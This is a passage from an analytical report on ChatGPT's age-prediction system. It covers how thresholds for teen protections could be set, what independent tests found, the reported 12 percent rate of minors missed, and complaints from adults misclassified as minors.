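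If OpenAI relied mainly on this feedback, it would see far more of the adults it had wrongly restricted than of the minors it had missed. Refining the model to restrict fewer adults by mistake could then make it miss more minors. OpenAI may have better data, because its help page mentions a separate notice that requires some users to verify their age, sometimes by a deadline. A compulsory check should produce a less self-selected group, but the page doesn't explain who receives the notice or whether OpenAI uses the results to refine the model.

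Rescorla and colleagues found little independent research on the accuracy of any company's behavioural age estimates. They argue that reliable figures would require platforms to share their data and algorithms with evaluators, or to test accuracy themselves and submit the results to an independent audit. OpenAI might reasonably worry that publishing its features and weights would teach minors how to pass as adults. That is a good reason not to publish them, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from an auditor.

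## What ChatGPT does when it is unsure of a user's age

In September 2025, OpenAI said it would "default to the under-18 experience" if it was not confident about someone's age or had incomplete information. Altman said the same day, "If there is doubt, we'll play it safe". OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) repeated the rule that December in nearly the same words.

In January 2026, OpenAI changed the wording slightly, promising to "default to a safer experience" in the same two situations. This may mean the teenage version, since the sentence comes soon after a list of that version's restrictions. It could also mean a version with only some of those protections, though OpenAI hasn't described one. OpenAI's current help page on age prediction doesn't mention uncertain cases, but this isn't evidence that the company has dropped the rule.

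### Two ways to read the policy

The policy could mean that teen protections apply by default until OpenAI has enough evidence that the user is an adult, however low the estimated probability that they are a minor. Or it could mean that OpenAI sets a low threshold, so that even a moderate probability of being a minor turns the protections on.

The two approaches treat new accounts differently. In the earlier example, someone who signs up with an adult birth date starts with about a 5 percent chance of being a minor, and the model has almost no other evidence. If OpenAI requires evidence of adulthood before giving an account the adult version, this person starts in the teenage version and stays there until the account has enough history. If OpenAI only uses a low threshold, say 20 percent, they get the adult version on the first day and keep it unless later signals raise the estimate above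 the threshold.

OpenAI hasn't said which of these it does. Making every new user qualify for the adult version would affect about 160 million adults on a service with 800 million adult users, if a fifth of them have new accounts, as the earlier example assumed. The available tests also suggest a threshold, because accounts that testers registered as adults stayed in the adult version, according to Common Sense Media's risk assessment *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

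OpenAI's wording also fits a low threshold, though this is weak evidence. In January it said the model estimates whether an account "likely belongs" to someone under 18, but that the protections come on when an account "may belong" to one. "May" can mean a much lower probability than "likely", which normally means more than 50 percent.

An in-between version might resemble OpenAI's approach to advertising, where it treats logged-out visitors, the users it knows least about, more cautiously than known adults but less cautiously than known minors. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, logged-out visitors can see ads, but only ones suitable for all audiences. Accounts identified as under 18 get no ads, and mature ads go only to eligible logged-in users. OpenAI hasn't said whether it does anything similar for accounts whose owner's age is in doubt.

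### Where to set the threshold

How low the threshold should be depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. C(minor) is the harm of treating a minor as an adult, C(adult) is the harm of treating an adult as a minor, and p is the probability that the user is a minor. Correct decisions count as zero harm.

Giving someone the adult version is a mistake only if they are a minor, so its expected cost is p × C(minor). Giving them the teenage version is a mistake only if they are an adult, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(adult). The teenage version is the better choice when its expected cost is lower:

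(1 − p) × C(adult) < p × C(minor)

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C(adult) / (C(adult) + C(minor))

The threshold depends only on how many times worse one mistake is than the other, so nobody has to put a number on how bad either mistake is by itself. OpenAI hasn't said whether it chooses its threshold this way, and the ratios below are invented.

Suppose eight accounts each have a 37.5 percent chance of belonging to a minor, like the one in the earlier example. If the estimates are accurate, three belong to minors and five to adults. Leaving all eight in the adult version makes three mistakes, and moving them all to the teenage version makes five. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent and the accounts should stay in the adult version. If missing a minor is four times as harmful as putting an adult in the teenage version, the threshold is 20 percent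 and all eight should be moved, because leaving them does 12 units of harm and moving them does 5.

| Cost of a missed minor, relative to a misflagged adult | Threshold | Account at 37.5% | New account with an adult birth date (4.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Adult version | Adult version |
| 2 times | 33.3% | Teenage version | Adult version |
| 4 times | 20% | Teenage version | Adult version |
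| 8 times | 11.1% | Teenage version | Adult version |
| 25 times | 3.8% | Teenage version | Teenage version |

The account with a 37.5 percent chance of belonging to a minor would get the teenage version if missing a minor counted as more than about 1.7 times as bad as misclassifying an adult, so a fairly mild preference for protecting minors is enough. The new account would start in the teenage version only if missing a minor counted as more than 20 times as bad. At that ratio, a low threshold would have much the same effect on new users as requiring evidence that they are adults before giving them the adult version.

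At a threshold of 20 percent, about four in five of the people just above the line are adults. Some adults would therefore get the teenage version even though the model had correctly estimated that they were probably adults. An adult who complains that ChatGPT "thinks I'm a child" may be wrong about what the model estimated.

A sensible threshold also needs accurate estimates. Allowing for overlap between the signals cut the estimate from 37.5 percent to 23 percent, which is still above a 20 percent threshold. In the extreme case, the estimate fell to 17 percent, which would put the same person in the adult version.

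The formula also treats all minors alike, although mistaking a 13-year-old for an adult is presumably worse than making the same mistake with someone who turns 18 next week. C(minor) includes only the harm to a minor that the teenage version of ChatGPT would have prevented. C(adult) depends on what that version takes away and how easily an adult can get it back.

### What the teenage version restricts

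A user in the teenage version can keep using their account without verifying their age. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features rather than a separate app or model.

The main difference is in how ChatGPT handles sensitive subjects. OpenAI's January list had five categories:

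- graphic or gory violence
- viral challenges that might tempt minors into risky behaviour
- role play with sexual, romantic or violent themes
- portrayals of self-harm
- material that encourages body shaming, unhealthy diets or extreme ideals of beauty

OpenAI's current help page doesn't list self-harm among its examples, but OpenAI named it as one of the areas with extra protections when it launched ChatGPT for Teens in August. The under-18 section of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, also calls for extra care with dangerous activities and substances, and with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

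Not all of these limits are outright bans. According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT "may respond more cautiously" to such topics, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that every answer will be appropriate. Adults can turn this setting on or off, but teenagers can't turn it off. Altman described a stricter rule in 2025, saying that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers even in creative writing. An adult novelist whom the model mistook for a minor could therefore lose the kind of help that Altman had promised adults.

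The August launch added limits on how ChatGPT presents itself. ChatGPT should avoid romantic language, and it shouldn't foster emotional dependence or suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. Constantin quotes Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, as saying that it also shouldn't call itself a friend.

### Study tools, ads and breaks

Much of ChatGPT for Teens consists of added features. Study mode guides a student through a problem with hints and questions. Homework reminders suggest study mode when a student seems to be looking for a shortcut, and study hours make it the default for new chats at chosen times. ChatGPT for Teens also has quizzes, prompts to help students start studying, and a warning to check for sensitive information before some image uploads. In July, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced more frequent break reminders for teenagers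 who spend a long time in ChatGPT.

Teenagers get no ads on any plan, according to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*. This is a small benefit for an adult on the free plan who is misclassified as a teenager, since adults who want to avoid ads without paying have to accept lower usage limits. Safe search is on by default for teenagers in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. Some fairly sensitive features remain available. For example, eligible teenagers in the United States can connect their medical records.

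### What still depends on a parent

Age prediction can turn on the content limits by itself, but it can't link a teenager's account to a parent's or guardian's. Some protections work only when the accounts are linked, which requires either the adult or the teenager to send an invitation and the other to accept it.

| | Teenage version, no linked parent | Teenage version, linked parent |
|---|---|---|
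| **Sensitive-content limits** | On, and the user can't turn them off | On, but the parent may be able to turn them off |
| **Study hours and quiet hours** | The user can set them | The parent can set them |
| **Voice, image generation and memory** | No parental control | The parent can turn them off |
| **Alerts about serious self-harm concerns** | No alert to a parent | The parent may get an alert |

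Quiet hours are times when ChatGPT is unavailable. Alerts can also cover eating disorders and cases in which OpenAI bans an account over conversations about violence. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that parents can't read the conversations and that either side can end the link at any time, though the parent gets a notice if the teenager does. Even if a parent turns off the sensitive-content setting, the account remains a teen account and keeps its other protections.

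Teenagers who gave a false birth date are probably among the least likely to have linked a parent. Without a linked parent, a teenager the model detects gets the automatic protections, but the family gets no alerts. In 2025 Altman said OpenAI would try to contact the parents of an under-18 user who was having suicidal thoughts, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent. The alerts OpenAI now describes go only to linked parents.

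Misclassified adults may also lose access to Trusted Contact, a safety feature that lets adults nominate someone OpenAI can notify about a serious concern involving suicide. Users must be 18 or older (19 in Korea), so an adult in the teenage version presumably can't use it, and they are unlikely to have a parent linked to their account instead.

### How well the protections work

A low threshold makes sense only if the teenage version protects minors. Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT between July and September 2026, about half before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and half after. The protection against explicit sexual role play held up, but others didn't.

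In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) examines how ChatGPT responds to teenagers in crisis. When clinicians had judged that a prompt needed a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33 percent of answers before the launch and 23 percent afterwards. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68 to 58 percent, but ChatGPT more often encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult.

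These figures compare teenage accounts before and after the launch, but finding C(minor) would require comparing teenage accounts with adult ones at the same time. The model behind ChatGPT may also have changed between the two rounds, as Common Sense Media acknowledges, so the new features may not have caused the decline. Still, OpenAI can't justify a low threshold with benefits that the teenage version doesn't deliver.

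Parental alerts also performed poorly. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent and held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no alerts arrived. Testing over several weeks produced four alerts. OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. This may explain some of the failures, but some of the accounts had been linked for longer.

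The homework features were easy to bypass. With study mode off, ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 runs, although it first showed a homework reminder in 91 percent of them. During study hours, a user could leave study mode by deleting the "@study" prefix from a message. These weaknesses are bad for parents, but they also mean that the homework features inconvenience a misclassified adult very little, and less than the content limits do.

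### The case for erring towards restriction

The best argument for OpenAI's default is that mistaking an adult for a minor is easier to correct than mistaking a minor for an adult. An adult who loses access to some content can usually prove their age, and can still use ChatGPT for most things in the meantime. A minor in the adult version has little reason to report the mistake and may be harmed in ways that can't be undone.

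An automatic default also reaches families that wouldn't set up protections themselves. Torney and Radesky write in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* (Common Sense Media) that most families get no benefit from parental controls, which people often find confusing or never set up. They support separate, age-appropriate versions for minors in principle, but want evidence that this one works.

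After the tests, Fowler, who works at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, called on OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it could show that its protections work. OpenAI had argued in July that keeping teenagers away from AI until they turn 18 would leave them less prepared to use it, and compared this to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet.

An adults-only ChatGPT would also make age prediction harder to use. Adults mistaken for minors would lose the whole service rather than some of its content, so C(adult) would rise sharply. The right threshold would also rise unless C(minor) rose as much. OpenAI would probably have to ask many more people for proof of age. A low threshold is tolerable largely because the teenage version is still useful to adults placed in it by mistake.

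### The case against

Adults who are given the teenage version are still at a disadvantage. Someone researching a massacre, writing a violent thriller or trying to understand their own eating disorder has good reasons to ask about subjects that this version handles more cautiously. The material is legal for adults, and many would consider their reasons for wanting it none of OpenAI's business.

Adults can get full access back by verifying their age, but many don't want to give a company a photo of their face. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* quotes one Reddit user who called the system a "Great way to force people to upload selfies" and another who would rather cancel their subscription. The digital rights group EFF (2026) opposes age-verification systems in general as tools of "surveillance, censorship, and exclusion". Arguing against face scans, EFF also predicts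 that many people who reach an age check will go without the content behind it.

Altman replies that the loss of privacy is "a worthy tradeoff" for protecting teenagers. OpenAI also stresses that verification is optional for anyone content to keep the teen protections, that OpenAI never receives the selfie or ID, and that Persona deletes them within seven days. This answers part of the objection, because EFF is mainly concerned with checks that people must pass to see anything at all, whereas an adult who refuses to verify can still use most of ChatGPT.

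But these assurances cover only what happens to a selfie after someone provides it. They don't help adults who refuse, who may stay in the teenage version indefinitely unless the model's estimate changes. If many adults refuse, C(adult) is much higher than the few minutes it takes to verify, and the threshold should be higher too.

OpenAI could reduce the conflict by using a different threshold for each protection. An extra break reminder barely inconveniences an adult, so it makes sense even when the user is quite unlikely to be a minor. Refusing to help with a novel is a greater inconvenience and should require stronger evidence. This approach would be consistent with a promise of "a safer experience", but OpenAI describes the protections as a package that turns on when the model predicts that a user may be under 18.

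## Minors the system treats as adults

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, in an article about adult mode, that ChatGPT's age-prediction system had at one point classed about 12 percent of minors as adults. This is the only public error rate for missed minors, and it came from the article rather than from OpenAI. Six months later, testers from Common Sense Media spent a week posing as young teenagers on accounts registered to adults, and the system identified none of them as minors. Much of the gap between the two results may come from differences in what they measured.

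### The 12 percent figure

Several outlets that summarised the Journal's report differ on whether the misclassification rate was current. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* places it at "one point" and The Decoder writes "at times", which suggests a particular test or period. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge About OpenAI’s “Adult Mode”*, cites inside sources and writes that the system "has been misclassifying" minors, which implies that the problem was continuing.

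Keegan writes in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* that the system mistook minors for adults "some 12% of the time". This almost certainly means that it missed about one minor in eight. If it meant instead that 12 percent of the accounts treated as adult belonged to minors, the system would do worse than one that treated everybody as an adult, because minors make up only about 11 percent of ChatGPT's users.

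OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof. In the reply as Engadget reports it, OpenAI doesn't dispute the 12 percent figure. The reply would be equally true if the system missed 2 percent or 40 percent of minors.

About 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, and 12 percent of that is 12 million. This fairly illustrates how a modest error rate can affect many people at OpenAI's scale, but it isn't a count of real cases. The rate could come from a test before the January launch or from the first weeks after it, and OpenAI has said it keeps adjusting the model. Nobody outside the company knows which accounts it tested, how it established their owners' ages, or what threshold the model uses to classify someone as a minor. OpenAI could immediately reduce the 12 percent by lowering that threshold, but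 this would restrict more adults. The rate therefore means little without the share of adults the model misclassifies as minors at the same threshold.

The multiplication also doesn't account for minors who give their real age. Anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 gets the teenage version regardless of what the model would have predicted, so the missed minors are mostly people with an adult age on their account. If one minor in five claims to be an adult, as in the earlier example, that is 20 million people. A system that misses 12 percent of them would treat 2.4 million minors as adults.

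But OpenAI may have calculated the 12 percent across all minors, counting those who gave their real age as correctly identified. In that case the system really would miss 12 million minors, nearly all of them among the 20 million who gave an adult age. Those 20 million are the minors the system is meant to find, and it would be missing about 60 percent of them.

Children under 13 add to the uncertainty. The minimum age for an account is 13, so any who have their own presumably gave a false age. Some will have claimed to be 14 and been given the teenage version anyway. Common Sense Media cites a survey by its own institute in which 40 percent of all 9- to 17-year-olds named ChatGPT as a chatbot they had used, but that figure doesn't separate children under 13 from teenagers.

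No later error rate had appeared by early December 2026. In August, Robbie Torney, who leads Common Sense Media's assessments of AI products, pointed out in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI had published neither a false-positive nor a false-negative rate. Torney added that the system "doesn't detect anywhere near 100 percent of teens", but gave no number. On its help page, OpenAI says only that "Age prediction is not perfect."

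### A week of posing as a 13-year-old

Common Sense Media tested age prediction as part of an assessment it published on 7 October 2026. The testers registered several accounts with an age of 19 and posed as young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, some during school hours and some after school. They talked about starting puberty, locker combinations, middle-school coursework, clubs and summer camps. They mentioned wanting a driver's licence and depending on their parents for lifts and permission. Eventually they told ChatGPT repeatedly that they were 13.

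ChatGPT took this into account in its replies. Fowler quotes one: "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." But none of the accounts moved to the teenage version, and ChatGPT never asked the testers to verify their age.

Nineteen was a sensible choice of false age, because a model that treated stated ages just above 18 as less reliable would have had one more signal that these accounts might belong to minors.

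In response, OpenAI told Axios that it welcomed independent evaluation but didn't believe the testing accurately reflected how its safeguards work in practice (Fried 2026, *Not safe for kids*). It also objected to the findings on parental alerts and crisis referrals, but those objections don't bear on the age test. OpenAI said the age-prediction system deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to make a prediction. It said users get added content protections during that time, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens.

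OpenAI therefore doesn't seem to deny that the accounts stayed in the adult version. Its position is that this is normal, since the test ended about halfway through the two weeks a prediction may take. The testers may not have known about this two-week period. OpenAI reviewed a draft of the assessment for factual errors, and Common Sense Media made corrections where it thought them warranted. The published version has a note about the three-hour wait before parental alerts work, but no similar note about age prediction. Instead, Common Sense Media asks OpenAI to clarify which accounts are subject to prediction and how quickly the protections should start.

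ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose services it evaluates. Its Youth AI Safety Institute, which did the testing, makes a similar disclosure in *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) and says it keeps complete editorial independence. Funding from OpenAI would be a reason to go easy on the company, so it does little to explain a damning result. But Common Sense Media is also an advocacy group, and a striking failure helps its case for keeping teenagers off ChatGPT.

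TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that the Family Online Safety Institute found weaknesses in age assurance using a simulated teen account in November 2025. OpenAI only began rolling out age prediction two months later, so the test doesn't show how well it works.

### Why ChatGPT can reply to a 13-year-old on an adult account

ChatGPT can discuss what it's like to be 13 with someone and still treat the account as an adult's, probably because one piece of software handles the conversation and another estimates the user's age.

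The language model that writes the replies works from the current conversation and, when memory is on, information from earlier ones. If that text contains "I'm 13", the model will tend to reply in a way that suits a 13-year-old. The account's age category is a stored setting. According to OpenAI, a different system determines it from signals linked to the account. Writing a reply wouldn't change the setting unless OpenAI had also built something that detects a stated age in a chat and passes it on.

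OpenAI hasn't said whether its age-prediction model uses ages that users state in chats. The only conversational signal OpenAI names is "general topics you talk about". If software reduces each chat to a topic before the model gets it, a message like "I'm 13 and my locker is stuck" might become "school", and the model wouldn't receive the user's age, the most useful part of the message.

OpenAI's public descriptions could easily lead a 13-year-old to assume that telling ChatGPT their age is the same as telling OpenAI. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that the teenage version becomes the default "if we predict you're under 18, or you've told us so". Ortutay (2026), in *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*, likewise reported that people who identify themselves as minors go into that version automatically. OpenAI presumably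 meant the age a user gives when signing up.

There are good reasons not to reclassify an account over one remark. The user may be a novelist writing in the voice of a 13-year-old, a father pasting in a message from his daughter, or a younger brother borrowing the account for an evening. But a remark can matter without being very reliable. In the earlier example, a new account with an adult birth date had odds of 0.05 of belonging to a minor, and a threshold of 20 percent corresponds to odds of 0.25. Saying "I'm 13" would carry the account over that threshold if minors were just over five times as likely as adults to say it. If they were 100 times as likely (another invented number), the probability that the account belonged to a minor would be 83 percent.

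Adults who say they are 13 in chat after chat, and who also ask about lockers and middle-school homework, must be very rare. OpenAI's preference for several signals therefore deals well with the case of the novelist, but it is a weaker explanation for the results of this test, where the accounts supplied plenty of evidence. The system may need signals of different kinds, such as hours of use as well as topics, and some of these may take more than a week to build up.

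Common Sense Media worries that parents will see ChatGPT address their child as a 13-year-old and conclude that the teen protections are on. ChatGPT's Age setting is a much better guide, but it has only two categories, so it probably doesn't show whether the weaker protections OpenAI described to Axios are active.

### How much a result of zero can show

Common Sense Media's test used a thousand prompts across what it describes only as "several" accounts. Because the system classifies accounts, the sample size is the number of accounts, not the number of prompts.

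Suppose there were five. If the system has a probability d of detecting such an account within seven days, and the accounts are independent, the chance that it misses all five is (1 − d)⁵. That chance falls to 5 percent when d is about 45 percent. In other words, a system that catches as many as 45 percent of these accounts in their first week could still produce five misses without extraordinary luck. For n accounts, the general formula for this 95 percent upper bound is:

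d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 63 percent with three accounts and 26 percent with ten. Anyone who mistook the 1,000 prompts for independent trials would get a bound of 0.3 percent and conclude that the system hardly works.

Even the 45 percent bound may be too low, because the accounts probably weren't independent. The same organisation ran them all from the San Francisco Bay Area, with prompts on the same themes. If one feature of the test stopped the system from reacting, five accounts provide little more evidence than one, and the bound for a single account is 95 percent.

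The testers may also have differed from real teenagers in ways that affect the model's predictions. They used ChatGPT during and after school hours. Some pupils do too, but steady use in the middle of a school day could equally suggest an adult at work. If there were five accounts, each sent nearly 30 prompts a day, which is probably a lot for a 13-year-old. At least one account was on a paid plan, which may be less common among young teenagers.

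In another respect the test was easier for the system than real life, because the testers repeatedly said they were 13. A teenager who lied to get the adult version has good reason not to mention that. If the system doesn't identify users as minors within a week when they state their age, it is unlikely to identify someone who is hiding it in the same time.

A more convincing test would follow real teenagers' accounts, with their parents' consent, for at least a month and report how many there were. If none of 30 independent accounts were detected, the upper bound on the detection rate would fall below 10 percent. The test's duration matters as much as the number of accounts, because a seven-day test can't show whether the system is slow or doesn't work.

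### Whether the test fits the 12 percent

The table shows how likely a test is to end with no detections if the system misses 12 percent of minors, and if it misses 60 percent. The higher rate would apply to minors who gave an adult age if one minor in five did so and OpenAI counted those who gave their real age as successes.

| Number of independent accounts | No detections if the system misses 12% | No detections if it misses 60% |
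|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 580 | 22% |
| 5 | 1 in 40,000 | 8% |
| 10 | 1 in 1.6 billion | 0.6% |

So the test result doesn't fit a system that catches 88 percent of minors with adult birth dates in their first week. A 60 percent miss rate fits much better, at least if "several" meant three to five accounts.

Time is probably the main explanation. OpenAI may have measured the 12 percent on accounts with months of history, and a prediction can take two weeks, so the system may not have made one after a week. Zaman and Garimella's language model also needed most of a person's history to predict an age bracket, so a slow start wouldn't be surprising. But Zhang and colleagues' system identified most minors from far less text, so a careful reading of the testers' chats should have been enough to raise suspicion.

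OpenAI has also had six months to change the model since the Journal's report. It may have made the model more accurate, or it may have raised the threshold after adults complained, causing the model to miss more minors. The test can't show which happened. It does suggest that parents shouldn't take the 12 percent as their child's chance of going unnoticed after signing up with a false age, because that chance may be far higher for the first week or two.

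### The conflict with OpenAI's stated default

OpenAI's policy for uncertain cases ought to cover accounts like these, because the information about them was incomplete. They seem to have had little history, and the age on the account, 19, contradicted the age in the chats, 13.

In January 2026 OpenAI softened its promise to give users whose age was in doubt the under-18 version of ChatGPT, offering "a safer experience" instead. But it still promised these users "an U18 experience" in a statement written early in the rollout, which appears in Better Internet for Kids' *About our SID activities*.

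If OpenAI kept every account in the teenage version until it had evidence that the owner was an adult, the testers would have been in that version from the first day, but they weren't. OpenAI either never meant its promise that strictly or isn't keeping it. It could still be using a low threshold, but only if the model hadn't yet produced an estimate for these accounts or had produced a low one despite everything the testers typed.

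The reply to Axios suggests a different arrangement, in which a new user gets the adult version with some extra limits while the system is still estimating their age. This is the closest OpenAI has come to describing a level of protection between the adult and teenage versions. It fits the phrase "a safer experience" reasonably well, but it isn't an under-18 experience, and a parent who had read the earlier promises would expect more.

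Common Sense Media reports that no extra safeguards appeared on the accounts, even after ChatGPT had acknowledged the user's age. That doesn't prove OpenAI wrong, because limits that apply from the first day would produce no visible change later, and questions about summer camps wouldn't trigger them. Testers could look for these limits by entering the same sensitive prompts in a new account with an adult birth date, a verified adult account and a teen account. OpenAI could also publish a list of the limits.

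OpenAI has a decent reason not to start everyone in the teenage version, since that would restrict many adults who had given it no reason to doubt their age. Common Sense Media still recommends that OpenAI treat every user as a minor until it verifies that they are an adult. This would catch nearly all the minors the system misses, but hundreds of millions of adults would have to choose between an age check and a restricted ChatGPT. Fowler leaves OpenAI the option of identifying teenagers much faster instead.

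Faster detection looks like the better first step, at least for users who state their age. OpenAI could move an account to the teenage version as soon as its user had claimed to be 13 in several separate chats, then let the model gather its other signals. Few adults would be affected, and they could verify their age. OpenAI's explanation to Axios is a reason to wait before making a lasting decision about an account, but a much weaker reason to keep the weaker protections in place in the meantime.

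### When a family wants to correct the mistake

Some minors whom the system treats as adults would accept the teenage version, or have parents who want them to use it. Neither the minors nor their parents can easily arrange this, because users can't edit their birth date in the Age setting and OpenAI hides the verification option there from accounts it already identifies as adult.

Teenagers who gave their real age have a clearer way to correct the mistake if the system later moves them into the adult version. They see a message about their new features and settings, and can select "Learn more" and then "I'm under 18" to start an age check. According to OpenAI, parents can't complete the check for them, so a parent who gets a notice that the protections are about to end can only try to persuade the teenager to keep them.

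OpenAI has promised not to show ads to teenagers, but Common Sense Media points out that this depends on recognising them. A 14-year-old whom the system treats as an adult can therefore get the same ads as an adult until someone corrects the mistake.

### Using ChatGPT without logging in

People can also use ChatGPT without an account, but age prediction, as OpenAI describes it, relies on signals linked to an account. A logged-out visitor has no stated age, account age or account history. The system would have at most the current conversation and the time of day, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it predicts age from those.

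In August, Torney and Radesky listed OpenAI's ability to detect logged-out teenagers as an unknown. They also wondered how easily a frustrated pupil could get around the homework reminders by logging out. Common Sense Media's October results don't answer either question, because its testers used registered accounts. OpenAI is careful about which ads it shows to logged-out visitors. It may be equally careful about what ChatGPT tells them, but it hasn't published a policy on that.

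## Adults the system treats as minors

Adults were complaining that ChatGPT had mistaken them for minors before age prediction officially launched in January 2026. In November 2025, while OpenAI was still testing the feature, PiunikaWeb (2025) collected Reddit and X posts from free and paying users who had received notices that they seemed to be under 18. The complaints continued after the launch, when TechRadar reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers had ended up in the teenage version. It warned that even a long-standing subscription to Pro, one of ChatGPT's paid plans, might not prevent this.

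One subscriber asked why paying by credit card hadn't already proved they were an adult. A card payment is some evidence of adulthood, and some age checks accept a credit card as proof. But Rescorla and colleagues point out that an adult can let a minor use their card. OpenAI also expects some paying users to be minors, since ChatGPT for Teens covers free and paid plans, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT for Teens is live*. A payment should therefore lower the estimated probability that a user is a minor, but it doesn't prove that they are an adult. OpenAI hasn't named payment as a signal, so the model may ignore it.

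OpenAI acknowledges that its system sometimes treats adults as minors. Its January announcement mentions users "incorrectly placed in the under-18 experience". An earlier version of its help page, quoted in jayrtaylor's *Now ChatGPT is Implementing "Age Verification"*, included the sentence "Sometimes we may get it wrong", which is more direct than the current wording.

### Why complaints can't give an error rate

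The system clearly misclassifies some adults as minors. OpenAI admits the error, and many people have complained about it, though a single anonymous complaint is weak evidence because someone on Reddit who claims to be 30 may be 16. One subscriber said that OpenAI corrected their age by hand after they replied to its email and explained that their Google account was more than 18 years old.

PiunikaWeb went further and concluded that the algorithm "appears to be making plenty of mistakes". That is very likely true in absolute numbers, but it is little evidence of how accurate the model is. The error rate is the number of misflagged adults divided by the number of adults the model assessed, and complaints provide neither number.

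If 800 adults post about being misflagged as minors, the model could be very good or very bad, depending on what share of misflagged adults post. If one in a thousand does, the model has misflagged 800,000 adults, or 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million adult users. If one in 100,000 does, it has misflagged 80 million, or 10 percent.

The number of complaints also depends on factors unrelated to accuracy. The thread that PiunikaWeb described had hundreds of upvotes and comments, but they came from people who disliked the idea of verifying their age to use a chatbot, whether or not the system had flagged them. Some misflagged adults never complain. Someone who uses ChatGPT only for spreadsheet formulas may ignore OpenAI's email and never ask for anything the teenage version restricts. Notebookcheck found on 19 August 2026 that OpenAI's help page still listed the EU rollout as due "in the coming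 weeks", as it had since January, so a shortage of complaints from Europe before then would not show how well the model classifies European adults.

OpenAI's own records of passed age checks are a better source, but they give only a minimum because they omit misflagged adults who never complete a check. That group could be large. Rescorla and colleagues cite reports from pornography sites that fewer than 10 percent of users complete an age check. The proportion may be much higher among misflagged adults on ChatGPT, because visitors to pornography sites have unusually strong reasons to stay anonymous, and some of those who gave up were presumably minors.

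### No published rate

OpenAI hasn't published the share of adults its model mistakes for minors, and no outside estimate had appeared by early December 2026. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August, it said it had begun publishing under-18 evaluations, but these measure how its models handle sensitive requests, such as those about self-harm or age-restricted goods, not whether the right people get the teenage version. The 12 percent error rate that the Wall Street Journal reported covers only minors mistaken for adults.

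OpenAI probably has an internal figure for how many adults the model mistakes for minors. Simo told reporters in December 2025 that the company was testing the model in certain countries to see how well it could identify teenagers "and not mis-identify adults", according to Briefly's *ChatGPT's 'adult mode' is expected to debut in Q1 2026*. Such a test would be hard to run without counting the misidentified adults.

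Measuring the rate wouldn't require a very large study. If the model flagged 100 people in a random sample of 10,000 adult users whose ages OpenAI knew, the estimated rate would be 1 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. Finding a representative sample would be the difficult part.

### How a small error rate affects millions of adults

There is no published rate for how often the system treats adults as minors, so this table shows what different hypothetical rates would mean. ChatGPT has about 100 million weekly users under 18 and 800 million adults. If the system misses 12 percent of the minors, it correctly places the other 88 million in the teenage version.

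| Adults misflagged (hypothetical) | Number of adults | Minors correctly identified | Share of flagged accounts that belong to minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 million | 88 million | 92% |
| 5% | 40 million | 88 million | 69% |
| 10% | 80 million | 88 million | 52% |

The share in the last column is the number of minors in the teenage version divided by the total number of people in it. At an error rate of 5 percent, for example, it is 88 million divided by 128 million. Even if the system classified 95 percent of adults correctly, nearly a third of the people it restricts would be adults, because there are eight times as many adults as minors.

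The share of flagged users who are minors depends heavily on the mix of users. In Zhang and colleagues' test, which was evenly split between minors and adults, more than nine in ten of the speakers their best system flagged were under 18. With the same error rates on ChatGPT, it would flag 90 million minors and 50 million adults, so fewer than two in three flagged users would be minors.

Even these figures probably make the model look better than it is, because the 88 million includes minors who gave OpenAI their real age. Among accounts with an adult birth date, the model has to distinguish perhaps 20 million minors, as in the earlier example, from nearly all the adults.

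The model correctly identifies 17.6 million of these minors if the 12 percent miss rate applies only to this group, but 8 million if the rate applies to all minors.

| Adults misflagged (hypothetical) | Share of moved accounts that belong to minors, if the model finds 17.6 million | Share if it finds 8 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 50% |
| 5% | 31% | 17% |
| 10% | 18% | 9% |

If the model misflagged 5 percent of adults, most of the people it moved out of the adult version would be adults, whichever way OpenAI did the calculation. That result depends on a made-up figure for the share of minors who lie about their age. The underlying problem doesn't depend on that figure, because teenagers who give their real age identify themselves, and the model has to find the much smaller group who lie among the same 800 million adults.

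Some misflagged adults will verify their age and return to the adult version, so fewer would be in the teenage version at any one time than these totals suggest.

### Accuracy figures with no known source

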